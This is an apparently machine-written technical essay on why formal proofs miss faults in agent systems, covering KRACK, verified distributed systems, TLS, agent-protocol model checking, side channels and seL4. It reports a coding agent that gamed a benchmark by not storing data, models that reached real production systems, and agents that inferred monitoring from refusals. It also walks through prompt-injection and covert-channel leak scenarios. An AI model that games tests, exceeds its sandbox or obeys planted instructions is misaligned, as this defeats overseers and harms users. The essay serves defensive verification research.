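| The property is not what people meant | The rule covers email but not chat messages | IronFleet, a proved server library whose specification allowed it to carry out one request twice |
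| The model omits a relevant step | The mail tool retries a slow message, and the model has no event for this | The Wi-Fi handshake, whose proof had no event for installing a key |
| An assumption about the environment is false | The mail server may deliver a message twice | Chapar, a proved data store that assumed a reliable network |
| The code departs from the model | The program counts approvals instead of storing one | TLS libraries that accept messages in a forbidden order |
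| A lower layer breaks the abstraction | The disk loses the record that a message used up its approval | Verdi, a proved server whose code ran out of stack memory |

The boundaries between these groups aren't sharp, since the omitted retry could also be described as a false assumption that the tool sends each message once. But the groups need different repairs. A refinement proof would expose faults in the fourth group, while only a person who knows what the company wants can recognise those in the first. The claim about PocketFlow's empty list belongs in the first group.

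Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, make a similar division for software written by coding agents. The *requirement gap* is between what people want and the requirements they wrote down, and the *model gap* is between the assumed environment and the real one. An *evaluation gap* occurs when a program breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions and the tests miss it. A sound proof about the program closes only the evaluation gap. In the table, the first row is a requirement gap, the fourth is an evaluation gap, and the other three are model gaps.

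Adding detail to a model narrows the model gap, but no proof within the model can show that the model includes everything relevant. Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception for closed problems. For example, if the only requirement for an 8-bit adder is that it return (*x* + *y*) mod 256 for every pair of inputs, a proof can cover the whole requirement, though not the adder's timing or power use.

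Coding agents make both gaps more dangerous because they try many versions of a program against the same tests. One agent, asked to speed up a data store, made it about six times faster by not storing the data. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program regenerated them on request and passed every correctness test. Fixing this requires both a specification that the store must keep arbitrary values and a benchmark with unpredictable ones. Weak specifications are also a risk when language models write them, as they did for containment verification, because a verifier accepts a correct proof even if the requirement it proves is too weak.

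Krentsel and colleagues also give an example of a false assumption about an agent's environment. In three of 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic reviewed, Claude models reached the production systems of real organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a partner had misconfigured the test environment. The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Nobody had proved anything about this set-up, but a proof that assumed isolation would have remained valid even though that assumption was false. The proposed repairs are to test the isolation before each evaluation and require agents to stop when the environment contradicts their instructions.

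### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point. This *four-way handshake* confirms that both sides know a shared secret and gives them a fresh session key. In 2005, researchers proved that the handshake keeps the session key private and confirms each side's identity. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* showed that the 14-year-old handshake was vulnerable despite the proof.

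The device installs the session key after it receives the third message. If the access point doesn't receive the device's reply, it sends the third message again, and the device installs the same key again. Each installation resets the counter that numbers encrypted packets. The encryption combines each packet with a stream of bits computed from the key and the counter, so a repeated counter value produces the same stream *k* for two packets *p*₁ and *p*₂. Writing ⊕ for the operation that combines them, the encrypted packets *c*₁ and *c*₂ satisfy

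*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = (*p*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*p*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂.

If two packets are encrypted with the same keystream, combining the encrypted packets cancels the keystream out, so anyone who can guess one packet can work out the other. An attacker who interferes with the radio traffic can force this reuse.

Vanhoef, in a white paper also titled *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, explains that the attack does not contradict the proof, because the attacker never learns the session key and can't impersonate either side. But the proof's model did not include when a device installs the key, so it could not express the requirement that each key be installed only once.

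A refinement proof would not have caught the flaw, because the standard's state machine required devices to accept a repeated third message and install the key again. A program that followed it exactly was therefore flawed. Windows and iOS violated the standard by ignoring the repeated message, which protected them from the attack on the four-way handshake but not from a similar attack on the handshake that renews the key for group traffic. A conformance test would have failed these two systems and passed those that reinstalled the key.

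A remark in the standard apparently made the fault worse on Linux and Android. It suggested clearing the key from memory after installation, so some versions of the Wi-Fi software installed an all-zero key the second time.

Vanhoef and Piessens proposed that devices install each key only once, or leave the counter unchanged if the key is already in use. Researchers later also repaired the model by letting the attacker exploit repeated counter values. The new model reproduces the attack when the countermeasures are absent, and it can be used to prove that certain countermeasures keep the keys secret. The agent frameworks that charge a card twice when a paused step restarts have the same kind of fault, because they repeat a step that was expected to happen only once.

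### Three verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems whose proofs cover running code, whereas the Wi-Fi proof covered only a protocol's design. All three systems keep copies of data on several servers, and the copies must stay consistent when servers crash or messages are lost. IronFleet and Verdi make the servers behave like one machine. Chapar, a data store, provides the weaker guarantee that nobody sees an effect without being able to see its cause.

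The team read the code, tested it with simulated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Unproved code connecting the server to its clients, the network and the disk, including the libraries and runtime underneath | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The proved protocols | 0 |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the first row made servers crash or hang. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one, so a client could see an effect without its cause. The developers suggested several repairs, including acknowledgements and a different transport protocol.

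Verdi had a similar problem reading from disk. If a restarting server couldn't open its saved snapshot for a temporary reason, the recovery code treated the snapshot as missing, and the server answered requests as though the earlier operations had never happened. The code should have distinguished a missing file from one it couldn't open. A payroll monitor could lose its state in the same way.

The stack overflow in Verdi came from the verified code. A function that lists the updates a server has missed calls itself once for each update. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function used up the stack and crashed the server that was helping it catch up. The proof established which updates the function returns, but it assumed unlimited memory. Fonseca and colleagues found this bug difficult to fix, and suggest either proving bounds on memory use or monitoring it in tests.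 The best-known break in a lower layer is Spectre, a processor flaw that undermined the confidentiality proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel (Böhme, 2024, *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*).

The specification bugs had not caused wrong results, but they would have allowed a faulty program to pass verification. IronFleet filters out duplicate requests, which occur whenever a client resends a message after a delay, but its specification did not require this. The team disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the verifier accepted the altered program. IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a bug, because their definition of correctness left the handling of duplicates to the application, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear. In Chapar, one check on an example client program only repeated the condition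 of the *if* statement around it, so it could never fail.

A fault in the verification tools differs from all five groups because there may be no valid proof. IronFleet's build tool read the verifier's first message, which reported no errors, and ignored a second message reporting that the prover had crashed. The distributed package also contained incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. Together, these two bugs let any program pass verification, even one that asserted something false. The developers fixed both. Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing the verifier with a false statement in the environment where developers build the final program.

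The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs, but found none in the verified systems. They found 12 in one year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, with at least one in each. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still impressive, since these protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

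### TLS libraries and forbidden message orders

TLS protects web connections. The sequence of messages in its opening handshake depends on which options the two sides choose. Security proofs for TLS typically assumed one fixed sequence, but a real library has to support many.

*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) traces the resulting bugs to a mistake in how programmers combined the message sequences. Suppose one option requires message A and then B, and another requires C and then D. A programmer who wants to reuse code may write a client that accepts A or C, followed by B or D. That client also accepts A then D, and C then B. If *m* options each have *n* messages, combining them position by position allows *m*ⁿ sequences, although only *m* are correct. Three options of four messages each give 81 sequences, of which 78 are wrong.

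The code that handles D may depend on data that C should have supplied, or the mixed sequence may skip the step that authenticates the server. As a safeguard, both sides of a TLS connection compare a code computed from all the handshake messages they have sent and received. But by the time they compare, the client has already run a protocol that nobody has analysed. The comparison also omits one type of message, so it can't detect when a message of that type arrives in the wrong place.

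The team sent valid and invalid message sequences to popular open-source libraries, and many failed to reject the invalid ones. Some of the flaws were harmless, but others let an attacker on the network impersonate a server, and several had existed for years. The libraries' developers released patches. The team also wrote a replacement state machine for OpenSSL, one of the most widely used libraries, and proved that it follows the correct message order for each option. The proof doesn't cover the functions that process individual messages.

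The same mistake could occur in agent workflows. Schneider's result about running two monitors in tandem doesn't prevent it, because together they accept only the sequences that both allow. A program that supports several workflows must accept any sequence that belongs to one of them, and such a program is harder to build correctly from shared parts.

### Checking the protocols that agents use

Agents increasingly communicate through public protocols. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to *tool servers*, programs that offer tools such as web search or file access. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, published in March, translated the text of five such protocols into TLA+ and checked them against 11 security principles. One principle limits delegation. An agent A may pass to another agent B only permissions that A originally had:

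delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A].

One principle requires that closing a session revokes its credentials. Another requires a record of every operation, which appears in the model as audit_count ≥ msg_count. This inequality is weaker than the principle, since the counts can match when one message has two records and another has none.

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this work in June under the name AgentThread. Besides MCP, it covers four other protocols. A2A lets agents delegate tasks to each other, and ANP handles identity between agents on a network. The other two are both abbreviated ACP. One manages communication between agents, and the other connects coding agents to editors.

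With AgentThread, people collect the documents, and software helps them extract each rule along with its source and its strength, such as *must* or *should*. A compiler turns the accepted rules into a TLA+ model, with separate actions for the protocol, the environment and an attacker. TLC checks each property separately, for runs of up to 12 operations. If it finds a counterexample, an adapter written for the protocol translates each step into calls to the real software. If the software has no way to perform a step, the team inspects the source code for the missing safeguard.

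The labels for the findings separate faults in the specification, the software and the model.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Spec-Fail | The specification permits the unsafe run |
| Impl-Fail | The specification forbids it, but the software permits it |
| Both-Fail | The specification is too weak and the software is unsafe too |
| Model-Fail | The model contains behaviour that the specification doesn't support |
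| Ambiguity-Fail | The specification has more than one reasonable reading |

Eleven checks on five protocols give 55 combinations. The team reports 35 specification-level findings, ten passes and ten combinations where the check didn't apply. AgentRFC had reported 33 findings. The paper's separate list of TLC runs has only 24 violated properties for the five individual protocols, so some of the 35 findings probably rest only on missing or weak wording in the specifications.

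Zheng and colleagues ran 80 implementation tests, up from 42 in AgentRFC. It is unclear how many findings these tests confirmed, because the main results mark 12 as present in both the specification and the software, but the summary of the tests lists 20. Those 20 include two for ANP and six for the editor protocol that the main results don't mark as confirmed.

The most useful results come from combining protocols. In one of the team's models, a program called a bridge passes the output of an MCP tool to agents that delegate tasks through A2A. An instruction planted in that output reaches the bridge, which then causes an agent to receive more authority than it was originally granted. Neither protocol records the whole chain of events. The team built eight such models, each joining two protocols or two copies of one, and checked 43 security properties. Thirty failed, compared with 20 violations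 across AgentRFC's five combined models.

The implementation tests covered only two of the eight combinations, so most of the 30 failures have so far been found only in models. But Zheng and colleagues describe how Snyk Labs, a security research group, demonstrated the underlying problem with an agent that used one tool server to read web pages and another to read files. An instruction planted on a page led the agent to read a local file and send its contents out. Each tool call was valid, and neither server could have detected that the combination was harmful.

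Nobody is clearly responsible for preventing this. The team checked who was supposed to provide each safeguard and whether the software enforced it. Apart from basic rules about message format and sessions, only ANP's identity check was both assigned to someone and enforced. No protocol assigned responsibility for what happens when someone combines it with another protocol.

### Why a counterexample is not yet a vulnerability

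When TLC finds a bad run, this shows that the model permits that run, but several other conditions must hold before an attacker can exploit it.

The model has to match the protocol and the software, and Specula's many false alarms show that it may not. Another part of the system may also prevent the bad run. The model of MCP failed a check that unauthorised requests are rejected, but in the real software the web transport made up for the weakness in the session layer.

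The property must also be something the system was supposed to guarantee. In one of AgentThread's counterexamples for MCP, which involves no attacker, a session opens and closes but its credential remains valid. The specification recommends limiting how long credentials last but doesn't require revocation, so Zheng and colleagues call this a gap in the recommendations. They reserve the word *violation* for breaches of rules that the specification states with *must*. A2A sets no limits on delegation, so passing on too much authority breaks the team's principle but not the protocol.

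Even violations of a *must* requirement can be hard to assess. MCP requires servers to remove anything dangerous from tool outputs (*sanitise* them). All five of the team's test instructions passed through the official software library unchanged, which the team counts as a clear violation of the specification. But it isn't obvious what code could satisfy the requirement, for the same reason that prompt injection is hard to prevent. It might be better for the agent framework to restrict what can happen after the agent reads such text, as Tether and FORGE do.

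A passing check is also limited evidence. The team says its results do not provide proofs that cover systems of every size or estimate how common these faults are.

### Security advisories for tool servers

Many published faults in agent software are more ordinary. Zheng and colleagues cite four advisories from 2025. One concerned a flaw in a developer tool for inspecting MCP servers that could let an attacker run code remotely. The other three concerned a server for Git, a system that tracks changes to code. The server mishandled file paths, allowed supplied text to act as an extra option to a command, and had a permission check that failed to keep requests inside the allowed repository.

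The usual repairs, all long established, are to convert a path to its standard form before checking it, to keep supplied text separate from commands and options, and to refuse anything outside an explicit list. A verified policy does not replace these repairs, because it may allow a Git call that makes a faulty server read a file outside the repository.

Code can follow a protocol's design exactly and still be unsafe. In a disputed case from 2026, security researchers reported that the way MCP software connects to tool servers on the same machine could let attackers run code. According to Zheng and colleagues, the protocol's maintainers treated the behaviour as intended, but projects that used it still needed protection. The editor protocol has a related weakness in its permission checks. It does not restrict where a coding agent can write files, and asking the user for permission is optional.

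### Does verification remove faults or move them?

A pessimist would conclude from this record that verification moves faults to just outside what the proof covers, where attackers find them. Böhme argues that we should assume any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws, partly because people often recognise a security property only after somebody has violated it. The Wi-Fi case supports him: the proof was correct and the handshake appeared sound for 14 years, which may have discouraged people from looking further.

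The three distributed systems support the optimistic reading, that verification removes the faults it addresses and leaves less to inspect, better than the pessimistic one. The proofs did not cause most of their bugs. Unverified systems also have code that reads from disks and networks, and Fonseca and colleagues found 46 reported bugs in the communication, recovery and logging code of the four unverified systems they examined. Only the five bugs in specifications and verification tools came from verification. These are harmful mainly when they hide another bug, so a proved component usually fails only if someone makes two matching mistakes.

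The code and specifications at the boundary also came to only a few hundred lines in most cases, and IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no bugs in its connecting code. The team built tests for these boundaries that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed the tests after finding the bugs, which inflates that figure, but the result suggests that the boundary can be tested systematically. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing and so has little reason to exaggerate the value of proofs, says that developers would introduce far more bugs into such protocols without a formal specification to start from.

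But removing one class of faults may leave most of a product's faults in place. Only 12 of the 555 bug reports from the unverified systems concerned the protocol, while 390 concerned storage and management tools. These counts suggest that proving a small core leaves much of the practical work undone, though they don't measure risk, because a protocol error can do more damage than a typical bug in a management tool.

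The boundary is also easier to inspect when it consists of code. Nobody could have found the Wi-Fi flaw by reading the few hundred lines around a proof, because the model left out a step and the standard specified the wrong behavior. For such cases, Böhme proposes using each new attack to correct both the system and the method that failed to detect it, as researchers did when they added repeated counters to the Wi-Fi model.

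The optimistic reading seems right for an agent with a few fixed tools, because a team can list and test every wrapper and event mapping. It is less convincing when users keep adding tool servers. Ten servers form 45 pairs, and a rule that holds for every pair can still fail when three servers are used together. Zheng and colleagues checked only pairs, because larger combinations would have made the search much bigger and the cause of each failure harder to identify.

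## Why a state-machine proof does not cover side channels

Secrets can leak even when a system does only what its policy rightly permits. In the payroll office, a correspondent could guess from slow replies that the agent had opened the payroll file, even though a person had approved every message. Proofs about state machines miss such leaks for two separate reasons: the model may leave out what the outsider observes, and a refinement proof, which extends the model's safety properties to the code, may not extend its secrecy properties.

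### Side channels and covert channels

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on confidential data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. If the program computes wrong answers, the customer has evidence of it, but a leak generally leaves none. The program could write the data to a file, which is fairly easy to prevent. It could also encode the data in its bill, or vary how heavily it uses the disk so that another program on the same computer can read the data from changes in the system's speed. Lampson called a route like the last one, which nobody intended for carrying information, a *covert channel*.

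Researchers now usually call a leak a *covert channel* when a sender encodes the information deliberately and a *side channel* when a program reveals it by accident. The slow payroll replies would become a covert channel if a planted instruction made the agent encode a salary in the pauses between messages.

A deliberate sender can leak more, because it chooses what to send and can encode it to overcome noise. Lampson pointed out that if a program has any effect on the system's speed, however small, a suitable code can use that effect to send information reliably, though perhaps very slowly. To be as cautious about secrecy as we are about tool calls in the safety proofs, we have to assume that the agent might use any side channel on purpose.

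### Why secrecy concerns pairs of runs

Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference divides users into those with high and low clearances. It requires that removing everything the high users do changes nothing that the low users see. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, restate it for a deterministic system whose set of traces is T:

∀t ∈ T ∃t′ ∈ T : high(t′) is empty and low(t′) = low(t).

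Here high(t) is the sequence of secret inputs in t, and low(t) is the sequence of inputs and outputs that low users see. Whether the system is allowed to have trace t depends on whether it also has t′, so examining t alone isn't enough to decide.

No rule that checks traces one at a time can separate systems that leak a secret through timing from systems that don't. Suppose the secret is one bit, and an outsider sees only whether a message takes two or five seconds. The possible traces, written as (secret, seconds), are (0, 2), (0, 5), (1, 2) and (1, 5). A system that always takes two seconds produces (0, 2) and (1, 2), and one that always takes five produces (0, 5) and (1, 5). Both systems keep the secret, but to accept them both, the rule must accept all four traces. It then also accepts a system that produces (0, 2) and (1, 5), whose delay reveals the bit.

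Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a *hyperproperty* as a set of acceptable systems, where each system is a set of traces. A system T satisfies a trace property P if T ⊆ P, and it satisfies a hyperproperty H if T ∈ H. Secrecy is one example of a hyperproperty. A limit on the average response time over all runs is another, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the other runs.

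*Observational determinism* is a version of secrecy that is easy to work with. It requires that if two runs look the same to an outsider at the start, they look the same throughout.

### A model without a clock

Suppose the payroll file lists planned dismissals, and the framework checks each approved message against that list before sending it. The framework sends the message after two seconds if the list is empty and five if it isn't. In both cases the events are *read, approve, send*, and the monitor passes through q0, q1, q2 and q1. The payroll model has no clock, so it represents both runs as the same trace.

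The usual state-machine proof correctly shows that this trace satisfies the approval rule. Proving noninterference for the same model wouldn't rule out timing leaks, because that proof would cover only an outsider who can see the order of events but can't measure the time between them.

If the outsider considers both possibilities equally likely beforehand, the delay on one send reveals log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the delay instead depended on the number of dismissals and had eight distinguishable values, all equally likely, it would reveal log₂ 8 = 3 bits per send.

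Network delays make the reading less reliable. If the outsider misreads a two-valued delay one time in ten, a send reveals

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits.

Noise gives less protection than this suggests, because the list stays the same from one message to the next. An outsider who takes the majority of three independent readings is wrong only 2.8% of the time. As a side channel, though, the delay can never reveal more than the one bit, no matter how many messages go out.

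A deliberate sender that could control the delay would not have this limit, because each message could carry new information. With a good enough code, and at the 10 bits per salary calculated earlier, the agent could leak one salary about every 19 messages on average, and every message could have a valid approval.

### Refinement can lose a secret

Adding a clock to the model doesn't solve the problem if the model leaves the timing open. Suppose the new model allows an approved message to leave after either two or five seconds. Both delays are possible whatever the payroll file contains, so the set of possible delays reveals nothing about the file. The code that waits five seconds only when there are dismissals is still a correct refinement, because the model allows each of its steps.

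Clarkson and Schneider give a simple example. A specification allows a system to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit *h*, so the possible outputs are the same for both values of *h*. One refinement of this specification always outputs *h*, which reveals the secret.

Refinement of this kind removes runs, which can't break a safety property because the remaining runs were all acceptable already. But secrecy in this example depended on the removed runs. As long as the system could have output 1 when *h* was 0, an outsider who saw a 1 learned nothing for certain about *h*.

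Safety proofs for agents usually let the language model emit any tool call, so the possible messages are the same for every payroll file. The formal model therefore automatically satisfies a secrecy requirement about *possible* messages. But a real language model chooses its words after reading the salaries, so its messages can reveal them. *Validation of Abstract Side-Channel Models for Computer Architectures* (Nemati, Buiras and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about processors, where people analysing information flow can't use nondeterminism to cover every outcome as they can when checking safety.

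The solution is to prove a stronger property. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly the hyperproperties that are *subset-closed*, meaning that if a system satisfies one, so does any system with only some of its runs. Observational determinism is subset-closed, because removing runs can't create a new pair of runs that look different. The specification with three possible outputs fails observational determinism, so nobody could prove the property for that specification and then find that the code violates it. But observational determinism also forbids harmless variation that an outsider can see, such as a scheduler's random choices.

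### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that can divide a computer into partitions and control what information passes between them. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, proved that it keeps the partitions' secrets, even if every program that runs after start-up is malicious and they all cooperate. The proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. It takes for granted that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code are correct.

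The property they proved applies to any two reachable machine states that agree on everything partition *p* can read, the scheduler's data, and the contents of every partition that may send information to *p*. After the same number of steps from each, *p*'s contents must still match. The team proved this for an abstract specification and carried it over to the C code by refinement, which was valid because refinement preserves the property. They estimate that this approach saved about nine-tenths of the work. Refinement can therefore preserve secrecy if people choose the property carefully.

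The seL4 model includes timer ticks but no finer timing, and this missing observable was harder to deal with. Partitions take turns on a fixed schedule, so the choice of the next partition reveals nothing. But the kernel doesn't respond to the timer while it is handling a request. If a partition makes a request just before its turn ends, the next partition starts late and may be able to measure the delay.

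Murray and colleagues describe this channel and a repair in which the kernel refuses requests near the end of each turn. They leave the choice of repair to each deployment because repairs involve a trade-off with performance. More generally, they state that their proof doesn't cover timing channels. They argue that nobody can fully exclude such channels on ordinary modern hardware, so the best we can do is reduce how much information they carry. Lampson had suggested this less demanding alternative for customers who could accept some leakage.

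In *The last mile*, Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) measured timing channels on the verified kernel, collecting 2,000 hours of observations. One channel used the processor's cache, and the other let a remote attacker exploit how long OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, took to run. The team also tested several defences, which had worked very well on processors a couple of generations older but were weaker on newer ones, where new channels had appeared. These findings don't contradict the proof, because it does not cover timing, but they do mean that a defence tested on one processor may not work on the next.

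### Time protection

The cache channel exists because a processor keeps copies of recently used data in fast memory that several programs share. If one program's data pushes out another's, the second program's next access to that data is slower, and that delay lets it infer which part of memory the first program used. Ordinary memory protection doesn't prevent this, since neither program reads the other's data. *Time Protection* (2018) calls memory isolation a solved problem, at least for kernels like seL4, but says that time isolation is not.

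Time protection extends the operating system's isolation of programs to timing. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) describes three measures. The kernel gives each program its own share of the caches outside the processor core. When it switches programs, it resets the caches and other state inside the core to fixed contents. It then waits until a fixed time before starting the next program, because how long the reset takes can depend on what the last program did.

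Researchers have tested this on ARM and x86 processors and ported it to RISC-V, an open processor design, with added hardware support. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) explains that software alone can divide the outer caches, but dividing resources inside the core requires hardware support.

Proving that time protection works on seL4 has been slow. The original plan was to extend the abstract model with a set, TA, of all the memory addresses the kernel touches while serving a program, and then prove that TA contains only addresses the program is entitled to affect. Carrying this result over to the C code would also require showing that the code touches no address outside TA, but the code does touch additional addresses.

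The new set also broke older proofs, because many of them relied on an operation changing nothing and the abstract model now changed TA in more than 125 places. Sison counts over 685 resulting breakages, beyond those the team had already repaired. A June 2026 talk, *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, was still about removing obstacles to the proof. It seems much easier to decide before starting a proof what an outsider can observe than to add an observation afterwards.

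### Adding the observable

For the payroll agent, we can attach a delay to each *send* in the model. More generally, an *observational model* labels each step s →ᵒ s′ with an observation *o* that an attacker might make. Two states are *observationally equivalent* if runs from each produce the same sequences of observations. The model is *sound* if an attacker using the channel can't distinguish states of the real machine that correspond to equivalent states in the model.

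A model can represent what an attacker observes without reproducing the exact measurement. On a simple processor without a cache, a program's running time depends only on which instructions it executes. Nemati and colleagues point out that we can therefore let the attacker observe the instructions instead of modeling the clock. This won't miss a timing leak on that processor, because two runs that execute the same instructions take the same time. It may raise false alarms, because different instructions sometimes take equal time.

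Next, we compare two copies of the system that receive the same public inputs. The list of dismissals is empty in one copy but not in the other. A pair of states is bad if the copies have just produced different observations. The payroll search reaches a bad pair at the first send, when the observed time is two seconds in one copy and five in the other. An ordinary model checker can do this search, because "the pair never becomes bad" is a safety property of the combined system. But the search is larger. The payroll workflow had 24 combinations of node and policy state, so two copies have up to 24² = 576.

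This construction is called *self-composition*. *A temporal logic of security* (2013) cites it as a reason to think established verification methods can extend to security. Clarkson and Schneider generalize it by proving that if at most *k* runs are always enough to show that a system violates a hyperproperty, checking that hyperproperty reduces to checking a safety property of *k* copies of the system.

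The result holds only if the model's observations are accurate, which has to be tested on real machines. Nemati and colleagues built Scam-V to do this. It generates a random program and two inputs that should be indistinguishable under the model, then runs the program with each input and compares the effects on the cache. Any difference shows that the model is unsound.

Nemati and colleagues tested three models of the data cache in a Raspberry Pi 3. In one model, the cache is divided into two regions. An attacker can examine only the first, and the model treats everything the program does in the second as invisible. But when the processor detects regularly spaced memory accesses, it fetches the data it predicts the program will need next. Accesses in the hidden region can therefore bring data into the visible one. The team concludes that many existing models are substantially unsound. They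 gave their attacker very precise measurements, so they don't claim that every difference it could observe would be useful in practice.

### No model lists every observable

Scam-V can show that a model is unsound, but finding no differences doesn't prove the model sound, and the tool compares only the channel its users chose to measure. Nemati and colleagues consider it infeasible to model every side channel of a modern processor, partly because manufacturers don't publish how some components behave. They define a side channel as something an attacker can read from the real system that the model leaves out. By this definition, the delay becomes an ordinary output once it is added to the payroll model, but other side channels may remain, such as message length or power use. Lampson had already doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex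 system.

Some channels can be closed without modelling their causes. Lampson proposed *masking*, in which the customer determines what goes into the channel and the operating system enforces it. The payroll office, for example, could release every message exactly five seconds after approval. If the work always finished in time, the delay would reveal nothing, whatever happened inside the framework. A late message could leak information, and the office would still have to recognise delay as a channel before it could mask it.

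### Comparing an agent with a reference agent

Even with the right observations, noninterference is too strict for most agents. Some have to disclose information to do their job, such as when they use the user's calendar to answer a meeting request. The equivalent integrity rule, that untrusted input must not influence trusted output, is also too strict. An agent that pays invoices has to use the amount on the invoice, even though an attacker may have written the invoice.

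Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, compares the agent with a *reference agent* instead. The reference follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its language model treats untrusted text only as data and never obeys instructions in it. Nobody has to write a separate policy about what may leak. Dongol uses three properties:

- *Relative security* concerns secrets. If two runs with the same attacker input look different to the attacker, the reference must also have two runs that leak the same secrets, possibly for another attacker input.
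- *Relative integrity* concerns effects. If the attacker can change what the agent does, the reference must be able to do the same things.
- *Relative robustness* requires relative integrity, and also that the reference runs that reproduce a leak have the same effects as the runs that leaked.

To state relative integrity exactly, let T(τ) be the trusted inputs of a run τ, and let TE(τ) be its trusted inputs and effects in the order they occur. For any two runs of the agent with T(τ₁) = T(τ₂) and TE(τ₁) ≠ TE(τ₂), the reference must have runs ρ₁ and ρ₂, from corresponding starting states, with

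TE(ρ₁) = TE(τ₁) and TE(ρ₂) = TE(τ₂).

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from Bob, and the invoice contains an instruction to pay Mallory instead. If the agent obeys, relative integrity still holds, because the reference would make the same payment if the invoice simply named Mallory as the payee. The attacker gains nothing by using an instruction rather than changing the payee, and the company has to fix this weakness in the plan. Relative integrity would fail if the agent obeyed an instruction to pay both Bob and Mallory, because the reference only ever makes one payment.

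Relative robustness catches attacks that the other two properties miss. Suppose a support agent uses a language model to check whether a customer's email contains the right credential, then sends the order details if it does. An attacker writes "you have verified me", and the language model accepts this for every customer. Relative security holds because the reference's replies already reveal whether an email contains a given credential. Relative integrity holds because an honest customer receives the same reply. Relative robustness fails because the attacker's email can release details for different credentials, which no single email can do in the reference. Comparing the credentials in ordinary code fixes the flaw.

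The proofs resemble those for refinement. Relative integrity follows if a simulation matches every step of the agent with steps of the reference that have the same trusted inputs and effects. Robustness follows if each run of the agent has a reference run with the same secrets, attacker inputs, observations and effects. With the reference fixed, both properties are subset-closed, so a defence that only removes runs of the agent preserves them. Dongol also proves that one class of agents has both properties whatever their plan. When such an agent first reads untrusted text, its monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, and no later trusted input restores them. This also blocks their legitimate uses, such as paying a genuine bill.

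These results don't cover side channels or the timing of effects, and Dongol gives an example where timing changes whether relative security holds. A user's approval allows one exact call, once. If an injected call is identical to the approved one, it uses up the approval one step early, and the monitor then refuses the agent's own call. An attacker who sees only the order of requests learns nothing new, and all three properties hold as long as the language model doesn't obey injected instructions forever. But if the attacker also sees at which step the call happened, they learn that the injected call matched the secret approved one, and relative security fails.

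Adding time to the observations wouldn't expose every timing leak, because the comparison can't detect a leak that the reference agent shares. If the reference agent runs on the same framework, it also sends its messages after two seconds when the list of dismissals is empty and after five when it isn't. The payroll agent would pass, and somebody would still have to decide whether the reference agent reveals too much.

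## Side channels measured in language-model systems, and their remedies

The delay in the payroll example is invented, but researchers have measured comparable leaks in real language-model systems. What leaks depends on the observer, which may be the agent itself, a website the agent contacts, someone on the network, or another program on the same computer.

### Refusals that reveal a secret

Suppose the payroll framework blocks emails to anyone on the list of planned dismissals. The agent has never read the list, but when the framework blocks a message to Dana, the agent can infer that Dana is on it. The agent can then pass this on in an email that contains no data from any file.

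A refusal leaks information only if it depends on something the agent isn't supposed to know. The payroll policy's refusals don't leak, because they depend on whether the agent has read the file and has an approval, and the agent already knows both.

In the main example of *Causality Laundering*, a monitor stops the agent from reading a protected file. The error message differs from the one for a missing file, so the agent learns that the file exists. A monitor that tracks only the data tools return would not stop the agent from revealing this in a later message. As evidence that agents draw such inferences, the paper cites a study in which agents worked out from refusals alone that somebody was monitoring them.

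The paper's monitor, ARM, therefore records refusals as possible causes of later actions. It keeps a graph of tool calls, the data they returned and the calls it refused. After each refusal, it draws an edge from the refused call to the next call, and it blocks any call reachable through such an edge. Nobody can check whether the refusal influenced the language model, so ARM relies on the order of events instead.

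The evaluation has three hand-built scenarios, only one of which concerns refusals. ARM blocked all three, while a version with a simpler record of where data came from blocked none. Checking a call took less than a millisecond. No language model chose the calls, and the paper doesn't measure how often ARM blocks harmless ones.

That rate could be high. ARM refuses the next call after a refusal, and the published algorithm records every refused call as a new refusal. As published, then, the algorithm would refuse every call in the session after the first refusal. But the paper says ARM can miss leaks that surface several calls later, which couldn't happen if all those calls were refused, so the implementation probably differs from the algorithm.

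A simpler remedy is a fixed-form reply that is the same whether a file is missing or forbidden. This hides the reason for a refusal but not the refusal itself, so it wouldn't protect the list of dismissals. To protect the list, the framework must make decisions that don't depend on it, for example by requiring approval for every message to an employee. Fixed-form replies also withhold the explanations that helped agents finish their tasks in the VeriGuard experiments.

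### Loops, errors and running time

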